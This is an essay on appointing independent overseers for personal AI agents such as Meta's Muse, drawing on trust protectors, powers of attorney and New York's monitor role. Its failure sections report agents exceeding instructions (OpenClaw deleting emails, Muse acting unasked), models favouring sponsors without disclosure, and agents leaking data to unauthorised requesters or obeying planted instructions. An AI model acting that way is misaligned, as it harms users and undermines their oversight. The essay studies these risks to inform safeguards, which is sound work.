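# Independent overseers for personal AI agents, modelled on trust protectors

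## What are a trust protector and a personal AI agent?

A trust protector is a person who holds powers over a trustee, who manages the trust, such as the power to block a decision or dismiss the trustee. A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person across that person's accounts and services. It sends emails, buys things and signs up for things, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Protectors and agents already exist, but the overseer is a proposal. It would be independent of the user and of the company behind the agent, and would have powers over the agent similar to those a protector has over a trustee.

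### Trusts and their protectors

A trust begins when one person, the settlor, hands property to another, the trustee, to manage for the benefit of a third, the beneficiary. The trustee becomes the legal owner, with their name on the bank account and the deeds, but may not treat the property as their own. A beneficiary can go to court if the trustee does. One person can have more than one of these roles. Suppose Ruth, who is 74, has $400,000 in savings and a daughter, Ana, who lives in another city and will inherit. If Ruth transferred the savings to a bank, on terms that the bank pay her an income for life and then give Ana whatever was left, Ruth would be both the settlor and a beneficiary, the bank would be the trustee, and Ana would be the other beneficiary.

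The bank in this example would be a fiduciary, meaning someone legally bound to use a power loyally and carefully for another's benefit. A trustee would be disloyal if they sold the family house cheaply to a cousin, and careless if they forgot about the savings for ten years.

Fiduciary duty lets a beneficiary sue a trustee who breaches it, but a settlor about to hand a fortune to a stranger would rather prevent the harm. According to Huber's *Trust Protectors*, an article in the American Bar Association's magazine on property and probate law, many wealthy Americans were in this position in the 1980s. They were setting up trusts abroad to protect their assets from creditors, which meant giving control to a professional trustee they did not know, often in an unfamiliar country. They therefore gave certain powers to someone they did know, such as a family friend, a lawyer or a close associate.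 If the trustee or the country proved a bad choice, this person, called the protector, could replace the trustee or move the trust to another country.

A protector has whatever powers the trust document grants. Huber points out that the title has no inherent meaning and does not oblige its holder to protect anything, but the same few powers are common. A power of consent lets the protector veto certain acts of the trustee, such as the sale of a particular asset, but not order a different act instead. A power of removal and appointment lets the protector dismiss the trustee and name a successor. A power of amendment lets the protector change the terms of the trust, for example to correct a drafting mistake or adapt to a new tax law. Some protectors have much broader powers and can remove beneficiaries, add new ones, or end the trust.

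*Trust Protectors* (2025), the American law firm Offit Kurman's guide for clients, describes a protector as someone who leaves assets and routine decisions to the trustees and steps in only when something has gone wrong. The firm's example is the estate of the singer Jimmy Buffett, where his widow and a former adviser were trustees with equal authority and quickly deadlocked. A protector could have cast the deciding vote or removed one of them.

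The law is not fully settled on whether protectors are themselves fiduciaries, despite how much power they hold. Huber imagines a settlor who names a friend, Jordan, as protector and lets Jordan decide which of the settlor's descendants will benefit. Because the settlor chose Jordan by name, the power may be purely personal, which would let Jordan use it at will, without having to be reasonable. If the document instead gives the same power to "the protector", whoever that turns out to be, a fiduciary duty is the more natural reading, since few people would want to give a stranger that much power to use on a whim. Even with a personal power, Jordan could not replace the settlor's family with Jordan's own as beneficiaries. American states differ over which reading applies when the document does not specify.

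Some American lawyers also distinguish protectors from "trust advisers", an older role for outsiders. Huber, following the lawyer Kathleen Sherby, says that an adviser controls decisions that would ordinarily be the trustee's, especially investments, while a protector holds powers that were never part of the trustee's job. Courts have usually held advisers to the same duties as a trustee. The overseer of an AI agent would have both kinds of power, because it could block a large purchase as an adviser would and rewrite the agent's instructions as a protector would. Calling it a "protector" is therefore not enough to determine what duties it would owe the user.

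### Personal agents at the end of 2026

Muse has the best public documentation of any agent for this purpose. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released it in the United States on September 8, 2026. Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, Associated Press). Meta then released Muse in Mexico, Singapore and Japan, and in the UK in late November. Muse is for adults only. Most people can use it free, and heavy users can pay $20 or $100 a month.

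The usefulness of such an agent depends on the accounts it can reach. Muse needs to connect to services such as email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home accounts, according to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site. The user decides which to connect and how much access to give each. Meta's launch statement, *Introducing Muse*, gives email as the standard example, where a user can let the agent read messages but not send them. A user can also limit a permission to a single task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The agent runs on its own walled-off computer in Meta's cloud and has its own web browser, so it can also fill in forms on ordinary websites.

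Muse differs most clearly from a chatbot in that it keeps working after the user closes the app, and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval. Meta says shopping is its most popular use. If a user asks for a pair of shoes in time for a birthday, Muse compares sizes, prices and delivery dates, prepares an order, and stops at the checkout. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each purchase needs separate approval, even when the user has already connected the shop and saved the card. Users can pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number so that the agent never handles the real one.

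These arrangements protect the card better than they ensure that the agent buys the right item. GeekRadar notes that an order for the wrong shoe size can still have a plausible total, so only the person looking at the order will catch the mistake. A standing request can also stay open for days, even after the conversation in which it began has ended.

A separate program called Sentinel decides whether to allow an action by Muse, block it or refer it to the user. Meta's executives told Axios that they had deliberately limited referrals because people who must approve every small step start to approve by reflex. Sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, need the user's approval, while lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead. The user can consult a log of what the agent has done and plans to do, and can watch the browser session, take it over or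 stop the task at any point.

All of these controls belong to the user. Meta's launch statement describes no one else who might receive an approval request or read the log.

Other companies are moving the same way, though some of their products still do single errands. Google's Gemini can phone a restaurant and accept a later table than the one requested, within a brief that the user approves before the call. Apple is testing a version of Siri that can look for free Saturdays and put them into a draft email. OpenClaw, another agent, became notorious when Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave it access to email and it deleted files from Yue's Mac. According to *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), a blog post on British policy, all the big technology companies have launched such agents in the UK or are about to.

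Ruth has a personal AI agent that pays her bills, shops, negotiates and invests within limits. Only the investing goes beyond what Meta advertises for its assistant, Muse. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) includes bill-paying among the things Muse can do, and Meta says that Muse can negotiate for its users, for instance to lower a bill or to get more for a car.

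### Who is who

Ruth's situation has most of the parts of a trust, although she has not put her savings in one. The closest thing to a trust document is her agent's mandate, meaning its standing instructions, permissions and limits.

| Role in a trust | Counterpart in Ruth's case | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Settlor | Ruth, who gives the agent its mandate | She can change or cancel the mandate whenever she likes |
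| Trustee | The agent | It owns nothing and has no legal duties |
| Beneficiary | Ruth | Ana will inherit, but has no claim on the money now |
| Protector | The overseer, if Ruth had one | The role is only a proposal |
| None | The provider, which built and runs the agent | Trusts have no such party |

With the agent, Ruth is both settlor and beneficiary, which changes Ana's position more than Ruth's. Under the imagined trust with the bank, Ana would be a beneficiary with rights she could enforce against the trustee in court, including a right to complain if the bank ran the savings down carelessly. With the agent, she has only the prospect of an inheritance. Ruth may spend all $400,000 on herself, through the agent or otherwise, without taking anything that belongs to Ana. An overseer appointed to protect the user would serve Ruth, and preserving the estate would not be part of the job.

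The provider is the hardest party to fit into the comparison with a trust. A bank that acts as trustee is responsible, as trustee, for what its staff and systems do. Meta has a different role with Muse. It decides which permissions a user can choose from, and it can change the underlying model. It also has a financial interest in what the agent does, since Ingham reports that Meta will take a fee based on the transactions Muse helps to bring about. Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's existing apps, according to Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Meta has promised to keep users' conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* points out that this is a policy the company could revoke, and that the system's design does not yet guarantee it. Meta said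 in September that a version whose contents it could not read would follow later in the year.

The first of two main differences from a trust is that the user is normally alive and able to revoke the agent's authority. Offit Kurman's lawyers advise that protectors are most useful in irrevocable trusts, where the settlor has given up the power to change things, and they value the protector partly as a check that lasts after the settlor has died. Ruth, by contrast, can disconnect her bank account from the agent this afternoon, without a reason and without anyone's consent. Much of the original case for protectors therefore does not apply to agents, and anyone who proposes an overseer has to find other grounds. The most obvious is that Ruth may not use her power to revoke. She will disconnect the agent only if she notices that something is wrong and is well enough to act on it, and the agent's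 selling point is that she does not have to watch it.

The second difference is that the agent is not a legal person. It cannot own property, make a contract in its own name or be sued. Ruth's savings stay in her name, and the agent only has access to them. In this respect it is less like a trustee than like someone acting under a power of attorney, a document that authorises one person to act in another's name. But that person, like a trustee, owes legal duties. A designer may want an agent to behave as a fiduciary, but no court can hold the agent to that standard.

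Regulators hold the companies behind AI agents responsible, rather than the agents themselves. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. It comes from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. Richard Nevinson, of the data protection regulator, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Ruth could sue the bank in the imagined trust if it lost her money through carelessness, but if her agent did the same, she would have to find a person or company behind it who was responsible for the loss.

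## Why might an AI agent need an overseer besides its user and its provider?

A personal AI agent can harm its user in three ways: it can make a mistake or exceed its task, it can serve the provider's interests, or an outsider can manipulate it. The user and the provider already guard against these failures to some extent. An independent overseer is worth having only if they miss a good deal of harm and the overseer would catch enough of it to justify the cost.

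### How agents fail their users

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw mistakenly deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make AI systems do what people intend. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Yue's account in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The real inbox was too large for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. OpenClaw condensed the session to make room, but the condensed version left out the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting. Some reports mention deleted files on Yue's Mac, but Yue describes losing emails, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an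 entry in a public database of AI incidents, puts the number in the hundreds. Yue could not stop the agent from a phone and had to run to the computer.

Yue called this a "rookie mistake". The instruction to wait was only text in the agent's memory, so the agent could lose it. If OpenClaw had never had permission to delete emails from the account, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

Meta's own agent has had trouble too. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that Muse took actions nobody had asked for. It also describes posts in which Meta employees worried that Muse could be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. If they were right, a stranger could read Ruth's letters to her bank.

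An agent can also work exactly as its provider wishes and still serve its user badly. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The company's standing instructions, which a user would not see, suggested favouring those airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose requests suggested a privileged background and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged.

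Some of the other results are more relevant to an agent like Ruth's. When the user had already named the seller they wanted, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the least likely to push the expensive flight, did not disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the relevant cases. The companies have since replaced these models. The experiments also measured only how models respond when a provider nudges them, not how often providers do so.

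A case from March 2026 is closer to ordinary use. Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, inserted product tips into about 11,000 pull requests, the notes in which programmers propose changes to shared code. A programmer, Zach Manson, found a tip promoting Copilot's features and a search tool called Raycast. Microsoft told Windows Latest (2026) that the tips were not advertisements and that a bug had put existing tips in the wrong place. Raycast's developers denied any advertising deal. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts the code, switched the feature off, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026). Even if Microsoft's explanation is right, the assistant put promotional text into its users' work without being asked.

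It is less clear how much steering harms people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. A chatbot that actively persuaded people got many more of them to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. But the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in whether participants would rather keep their book or have a dollar, so there was no clear evidence that the chatbot left people worse off.

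A model takes in everything it reads as the same kind of input, whether it comes from the user, a website or a stranger's email, and outsiders can exploit this. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites a case documented by Shapira and colleagues (2026), in which agents handed over 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and Social Security numbers. The person asking was not the owner and had merely said the request was urgent.

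Defences against hidden instructions have improved quickly. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, tried 72 attacks ten times each on coding agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read. No attack succeeded against three of Anthropic's Claude models while an automatic check screened their actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). 5.8% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic review switched on, and 19% succeeded when it had full access and no review. Anthropic commissioned the test and sells Claude, and OpenAI updated its review shortly before the results came out. Still, the gap suggests that much of this risk depends on which provider Ruth chooses.

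### Why the user misses things

The user, who approves the agent's actions, is the obvious person to catch all this. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That figure alone shows little about how well users catch problems, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval.

In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them a coding job in a test environment. Partway through, one ordinary permission request changed into a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

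Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working on somebody else's project and might have been more careful with their own. The numbers also don't apply directly to Ruth, because a request to spend $90 on shoes is easier to judge than a line of code. But the decline over a session is what one would expect if people approve by reflex, and Meta's executives gave reflexive approval as their reason for limiting how often Muse asks for approval.

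People oversee an agent better when it asks them larger questions less often. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Ruth might well read a proposal to move $50,000 into a bond fund but approve the fortieth grocery order without reading it.

Ruth can judge only what is on the screen, however carefully she reads it. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University issue brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that a consumer may never see the options an agent passed over. If the agent asks to renew Ruth's home insurance for $1,100, its request can be completely accurate and still leave out a $700 quote from another insurer.

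Illness weakens a user's ability to supervise an agent. Sitkoff (2004), in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, notes that someone who acts for another person can normally ask what that person wants, which also makes it easier for that person to keep watch. This no longer works under a durable power of attorney once the person who granted it can't manage their own affairs, yet the power stays in force. An AI agent raises the same concern because it will go on paying bills and buying things while its user spends a month in hospital or is in the early stages of dementia. Whether an overseer should then be able to overrule the user is a separate and harder question.

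### Why the provider is a conflicted check

The provider can watch every action, never tires and knows the system better than anyone else. It also has good reasons to prevent mistakes and manipulation, because they embarrass it and drive customers away. But its incentives are less reliable where its own revenue is involved.

Genasci Smith and colleagues use Amazon as their example. Its "Buy for Me" feature, introduced in April 2025, lets an agent buy from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made this part of a broader assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a user's purchase history, preferences and audio data. Shoppers get more choice, but Amazon keeps them in its app, collects data on what they buy from its competitors, and could steer recommendations toward its advertisers. Genasci Smith and colleagues object that users cannot know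 how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives, though they do not show that Amazon steers its recommendations. Ruth would be in a similar position with an agent like Muse, because Meta takes a fee on its transactions.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer has a conflict of interest if it profits from engagement, the time and attention that users give a product, and also controls what users see. The conflict exists even if nobody has yet come to harm. Correcting the system's behaviour after a complaint does not remove it, so the developer will make its next decision under the same conflict.

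It may also be unclear which company to complain to. Cheong and colleagues argue that the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, assumes that one person gives instructions and another carries them out, but several parties shape an AI agent at once. The trainer sets the model's basic dispositions. The host runs the model on its servers under its own policies. The developer adds instructions, tools and memory, and then the user says what they want. One company can fill several of these roles, but Ruth can inspect only her own part. When the insurance costs too much, the cause could be the model's training, the developer's hidden instructions or Ruth's own vague request.

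Companies can take advantage of this confusion. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, discussed Yue's emails at a technology conference in Barcelona and warned of "accountability laundering", in which a company blames its algorithm for what went wrong. She wants audits that trace an agent's actions from end to end and establish who was responsible (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

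### Could the law make the provider loyal?

Many scholars would rather change the provider's duties than add another party. In 2015 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating technology companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of a financial adviser, because they hold so much personal data. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a broader duty of loyalty. According to Cheong and colleagues, the idea stayed largely academic, partly because a platform serves many users with conflicting interests and rarely acts for any one of them. An agent that books Ruth's flights does act for her, which makes the comparison with a fiduciary more natural.

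Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose such a duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with health care and finance. They place the duty on the companies because nobody can sue the software. The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and could not steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially undermined the users' interests. They would also need users' informed consent to use their data for anything except carrying out instructions, and affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would create the duty themselves, since agency law requires a degree of direct control over the agent that users do not have.

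Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that a system built to seem like a trusted adviser should have an adviser's obligations, including warning users about conflicts of interest. Erickson thinks the likeliest objections are that a tool cannot owe duties, that the standard is impractical, and that a system acting in users' "best interests" may stop doing what they ask. Erickson answers the first by placing the duty on companies and the second by pointing to doctors and lawyers, who work under similar duties. The third has no complete answer, because somebody has to decide which risks a user may take. Consumer Reports' *Engineering "Loyalty By Design" In Agentic Systems* suggests instead that a trusted organisation should operate the agent, under rules and bylaws that put the consumer first. This would change who the provider is but would not add an overseer.

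A duty of loyalty would give Ruth a claim against a provider that cheated her, but she would still have to discover the cheating. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that private lawsuits would not be enough, because users cannot see this kind of breach and usually lose little from each one. They therefore also recommend that companies report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Cheong and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that today's agents cannot meet a fiduciary's duties at all and that harm is hard to trace through the many companies involved. An overseer could help users notice breaches, at least those that cause large losses.

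Steering is harder for an overseer to detect. Wu and colleagues needed 100 trials in each condition to measure how often a model favoured sponsors, but Ruth may buy only one flight a year, so someone who watched only her agent would see a single expensive ticket with a plausible explanation. An overseer with thousands of clients could compare their purchases. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* proposes independent review of how companies train and evaluate their systems, which would address the conflict at its source for every user.

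### What law and products allow now

None of the proposed duties binds providers of AI agents in general today. Erickson writes that conversational AI systems currently owe their users no fiduciary duty. Senator Mark Warner proposed an AI AGENT Act in June 2026 that would bar agents from benefiting their providers in ways that harm the user and have the FTC keep a registry of trusted providers. The bill was still a discussion draft in August. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, but its AI cases have mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do.

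Genasci Smith and colleagues survey these laws and proposals and describe none that would let an independent person veto a consumer agent's actions or remove the agent. Meta describes no such role for Muse either. Someone a court appoints to manage a user's affairs could presumably disconnect the user's agent, but that power would come from the user's incapacity, not from any law about agents.

Anthropic lets a company's administrators choose the default mode in which Claude Code runs for all employees, or switch off the automatic approval of actions. So it is technically feasible for someone other than the user to set limits on an agent. Unlike these administrators, who act for the employer, Ruth's overseer would have to act for Ruth.

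### What would an overseer be worth to Ruth?

Economists use the term "agency costs" for the losses that arise when one person acts for another whose interests differ. Sitkoff takes the standard definition from the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who add together three things: what the principal (the person being served) spends on monitoring; what the agent spends on giving assurances, such as a guarantee; and the harm that remains despite both.

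Sitkoff illustrates the problem with an estate agent on a 5% commission. Another $10 of effort would raise the price of a house by $100, but the estate agent would receive only $5 of that and so does not bother. The seller cannot see the missing effort or tell whether a disappointing price is the estate agent's fault or the market's. An AI agent does not get lazy, but if Ruth's insurance went up, she would be just as unable to tell why.

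A trust protector reduces agency costs by watching the trustee but adds new ones, because the protector may also be careless or disloyal. Sitkoff expects the reduction to exceed the added costs in most trusts. One reason is that the protector only has to supervise a professional, so a settlor can choose a loyal friend who would make a poor investment manager. This argument is theoretical, without measurements, and the balance may be different for Ruth, who can still step in herself.

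A rough calculation shows what it depends on. **All the figures here are assumptions for illustration, and none is an estimate from data.** Suppose that, after Ruth's own checks and the provider's, there is still a 2% chance each year that the agent will lose her $40,000, and that an overseer would prevent 60% of such losses. The yearly benefit is

0.02 × 0.6 × $40,000 = $480.

Against this, suppose the overseer charges $300 a year and wrongly blocks things Ruth wanted, which costs her another $60. Suppose also that it has a 0.2% chance each year of abusing the role and costing her $40,000, which adds an expected $80. The costs total $440, so Ruth gains $40 a year on average.

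That is a thin margin, and modest changes to one assumption at a time can reverse it:

| Assumption changed | Ruth's yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|
| None | +$40 |
| Chance of a loss is 4%, because Ruth is ill and checks less | +$520 |
| Chance of a loss is 1%, because Ruth checks more | −$200 |
| Overseer prevents 50% of losses | −$40 |
| Overseer prevents 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands | −$331 |
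| Fee is $400 | −$60 |
| Chance of abuse is 0.5% | −$80 |

The row with 13.6% matters because an overseer can also approve actions by reflex. There is little reason to expect a person who checks dozens of routine actions a day for Ruth to stay more alert than the testers did. The 60% would also be too high if the overseer tended to miss the same things as Ruth or the provider, because it covers only losses that they had already missed.

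A $40,000 loss may hurt a 74-year-old who cannot earn the money back more than averages suggest, but the usual correction for this makes little difference here. If Ruth values money by the logarithm of her wealth, a common assumption in economics, the gain rises from $40 to only about $61, partly because abuse by the overseer would also hurt her more. The gain depends most on how well Ruth watches her agent, which could change a great deal over the years she uses it.

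### The case against an overseer

A user who pays attention already has much of the protection for free. Ruth can disconnect the agent whenever she likes, and a well-worded request can help a lot. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a rerun of four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Adding a user prompt of about thirty tokens (roughly two dozen words) removed the bias toward sponsored products in every model. The prompt did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, and it helps only users who know to ask. But teaching Ruth to ask for a comparison would cost far less than $300 a year.

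Better design could also partly replace an overseer. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that providers should ask fewer, larger questions. Automatic checks can handle many of the remaining requests. Neither change addresses the provider's conflict of interest, but an overseer who sees only Ruth's purchases would also struggle to address it. The overseer's advantage is therefore clearest for large, unusual actions by users who may not be well enough to judge them.

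Ruth would also give up some privacy. To judge whether a payment makes sense, an overseer may need to see her bank statements, her letters and perhaps her medical appointments. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to many accounts can infer things its user never disclosed, such as financial distress or cognitive decline. Anyone who can read the agent's records could infer the same. The calculation leaves out this loss of privacy. If Ruth would pay even $41 a year to keep a stranger out of her correspondence, the overseer is no longer worth having.

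Finally, an overseer gives criminals another way to attack an agent. The agents that released 124 emails did so for someone who had no authority over them and only claimed to be in a hurry. A message that seemed to come from the overseer might be more persuasive, and a thief who stole the overseer's password could use the overseer's actual powers. In Ruth's case, the overseer brings no net gain if the yearly chance of losing $40,000 through the overseer's dishonesty or a stolen password is 0.3% instead of 0.2%.

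## Should a relative or a paid professional be the overseer?

Whether an overseer is worth having depends largely on their fee and how likely they are to abuse the role, and relatives and professionals differ on both. Ana would probably work for nothing, and she knows that her mother, Ruth, hates cruises and put a new roof on the house last year. But Ana will inherit whatever Ruth does not spend, which could tempt her to abuse the role. A professional would have no claim on the estate and might be better at judging an investment proposal, but would charge a fee and know Ruth mainly through her paperwork.

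The closest evidence on relatives comes from powers of attorney. Lawyers call the holder of such a power an attorney, even one with no legal training. An attorney can move money and an overseer with only a veto could not, so the evidence is a better guide to how relatives behave around an older person's savings than to what Ana would do as overseer.

### How often do relatives misuse powers of attorney?

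In Australia, older people who grant a power of attorney mostly give it to their children. The Australian Institute of Family Studies surveyed 7,000 people aged 65 and over in 2020, excluding care home residents. Among those with an active power of attorney, 70% had appointed a son or daughter and only 2% a friend, according to the institute's *Elder abuse in Australia*.

It is much harder to establish how many people holding a power of attorney abuse their position, and the answer depends on whom researchers ask. Lawyers report little abuse. *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* (Whitton, 2007) compares three American surveys of lawyers. In one, 68% of respondents had no personal knowledge of any abuse. In another, 62% thought misuse occurred in 1% or less of the cases they knew about. In the third, 53% had come across fewer than five incidents. But these lawyers would mostly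 have known about clients who took legal advice, and Whitton notes that nobody had studied whether abuse was more common among people who signed a power without it.

Official figures for England and Wales are also low. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports 10.6 million registered powers and 13,183 concerns raised that year, or about one for every 800 powers. The office accepted 3,645 of these concerns for investigation. Of the investigations it carried out, 13% led to court action and 82% needed nothing further because the office had either resolved the problem or found no evidence of one. These figures exclude unreported abuse and don't separate relatives from professionals.

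People with direct experience report more trouble. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Empowering futures* (2024) surveyed 3,029 adults online, 1,059 of whom had granted or held a financial power of attorney. Nine per cent of this group said they had experienced negative consequences themselves. Negative consequences include more than theft, and an online survey will miss many people with dementia, who are the easiest to steal from.

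The Australian Institute of Family Studies found that 13% of older people with an active power had experienced some form of elder abuse, compared with 17% of those without one. This difference doesn't show that the power protected them, because the figures include every kind of abuse and poorer people were less likely to have a power in the first place.

Victims often fail to notice when an attorney steals from them, though none of this suggests that most attorneys do. *The New York State Cost of Financial Exploitation Study* (Huang and Lawitz, 2016) analysed 928 reports of suspected exploitation, most of them from 31 local adult protection offices. Caseworkers found supporting evidence in 479 cases and judged that half the victims in those cases were largely unaware of what was happening. Only 2% of all the reports came from the alleged victim. Losses came to about $52,000 per verified case,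 somewhat more than the $40,000 loss in the calculation for Ruth.

Relatives were the perpetrators in 67% of the verified cases. In an earlier study of older New Yorkers, summarised by Medical Xpress (2014), the share was 57.9%, with adult children the most common offenders. Friends and neighbours accounted for 16.9% and paid home aides for 14.9%. These shares do not show how likely a given relative is to steal. If children hold 70% of powers of attorney, they will commit most of the abuse of those powers even if they are as honest as anyone else. Many of the New York perpetrators may also have had no power of attorney.

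Bolkan, Teaster and colleagues collected more than 400 confirmed cases of abuse from protective services in six American counties for *Abuse of Vulnerable Older Adults by Designated Surrogate Decision Makers* (2020). In 47% of the cases, the perpetrator made decisions for the victim or claimed the right to, usually as a relative with a power of attorney. Because every case involved abuse, the study cannot show how many such relatives behave well, and Bolkan and colleagues wrote that no reliable data existed on the extent of the problem.

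Court judgments give a better idea of how relatives come to misuse money. In *Exploring Financial Abuse as a Feature of Family Life*, Dalley, Gilhooly and colleagues read 34 cases from 2015 in the Court of Protection, which handles the affairs of people in England and Wales who lack mental capacity. They found signs of financial misbehaviour in 18, family disputes in 23, and both in 14. Only contested cases get this far, so the proportions don't show how common these problems are in ordinary families. In one case, a son had charged his mother £400 a day for visiting her and acting as her attorney. He argued that her estate didn't need protecting because, as the sole heir, he effectively owned it. In another, a brother and sister had together taken more than £42,000 from their mother's account, which they regarded as an inheritance they could draw on early.

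### Ana as overseer

Ana also expects to inherit, but as an overseer who could only block payments, she could not pay herself. Her conflict of interest would instead affect which payments she blocked. If Ruth wanted to spend $15,000 on a trip with a friend, and could easily afford it, the trip would still reduce Ana's inheritance by $15,000.

Dalley and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two sisters had used their mother's money to pay off a mortgage and fund building work, and their brother asked to take over. The judge agreed that the sisters had abused their position but sensed that the brother was "motivated partly by a desire to salvage his own inheritance". An heir may be good at spotting waste but a poor judge of what an older person should spend on herself. The risk would grow if Ana could also rewrite the agent's instructions, because she could then redirect money much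 as an attorney can.

Even an honest relative may not be able to do the job well. The same judge wrote of another attorney that he might be "an affectionate and attentive stepson" but had been hopeless in the role. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's survey, only 25 per cent of attorneys felt they had understood their responsibilities very well when they started. Sixteen per cent of attorneys and the people who appointed them wrongly thought an attorney need not keep records.

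Ruth can reduce these risks by asking some awkward questions before she chooses an overseer. In the same survey, 37% of the people who had granted a power said their attorney had at least one known risk factor for elder abuse, such as financial stress, an addiction or financial dependence on them. If Ana were in debt, Ruth would have a good reason to choose someone else. Ruth should also be able to change her mind later, since 24% of the people who had granted a power had changed or cancelled it, or had wanted to, most often because the relationship had changed.

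Many people have nobody like Ana. Twenty-nine per cent of those who had granted a power of attorney had nobody they would feel comfortable talking to if they became worried about their attorney.

### New York's monitor

New York already lets people who grant a power of attorney appoint a monitor to oversee the attorney. The idea goes back to the New York State Law Revision Commission's *Recommendation on Proposed Revisions to the General Obligations Law Powers of Attorney* (2007), which compared the monitor to a trust protector. The commission wanted someone to be able to check on the attorney without the expense of going to court, especially once the person who granted the power could no longer direct or dismiss the attorney.

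Suppose Ruth gave her nephew a power of attorney and wanted Ana to be the monitor. The standard document, the New York State Senate's *Statutory short form power of attorney*, has an optional section that Ruth would initial and fill in with Ana's name and address. The nephew would have to sign the form to accept his role, but it has no place for Ana to accept hers.

Ana could then demand a record of everything the nephew had received, paid out or agreed to on Ruth's behalf. Under the New York State Senate's *Appointment of monitor* (2014), she could also get such records from third parties, such as Ruth's bank. This right is valuable because a dishonest attorney may well falsify his or her own records.

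Under the New York State Senate's *Standard of care; fiduciary duties; compelling disclosure of record* (2021), the nephew would have fifteen days to respond to Ana's written request for the records. If he did not, she could ask a court to order him to produce them. She could also ask it to remove him for breaching his duties or being unfit for the role. The New York State Senate's *Special proceedings* (2021) gives any child of the person who granted the power the same right to seek removal, so Ana could do that without being the monitor. But without the monitor's right to see the records, she might have little evidence to show the judge.

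A monitor cannot stop a payment or dismiss the attorney. Ruth could revoke the nephew's power at any time while she was of sound mind, but after that only a court could remove him against his will. The statute does not impose a fiduciary duty on monitors, so Ana could accept the role and never ask for a bank statement. According to FindLaw's *Appointment of monitor*, this wording was still in force in January 2026.

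None of this applies to Ruth's AI agent, because a power of attorney appoints a person. It is also unclear how many New Yorkers use monitors. In *The Particulars of a Power of Attorney in New York*, a law firm's guide for clients, Scott (2026) says that many people do not know they can appoint one, but gives no figures. Optional safeguards may be unpopular in general. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's survey, only 27% of people who granted a power had considered setting limits or conditions on it.

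### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

Since May 2026, OpenAI has let adult ChatGPT users name someone the company may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. American brokers also ask customers to name a "trusted contact", mainly to protect the customers' money.

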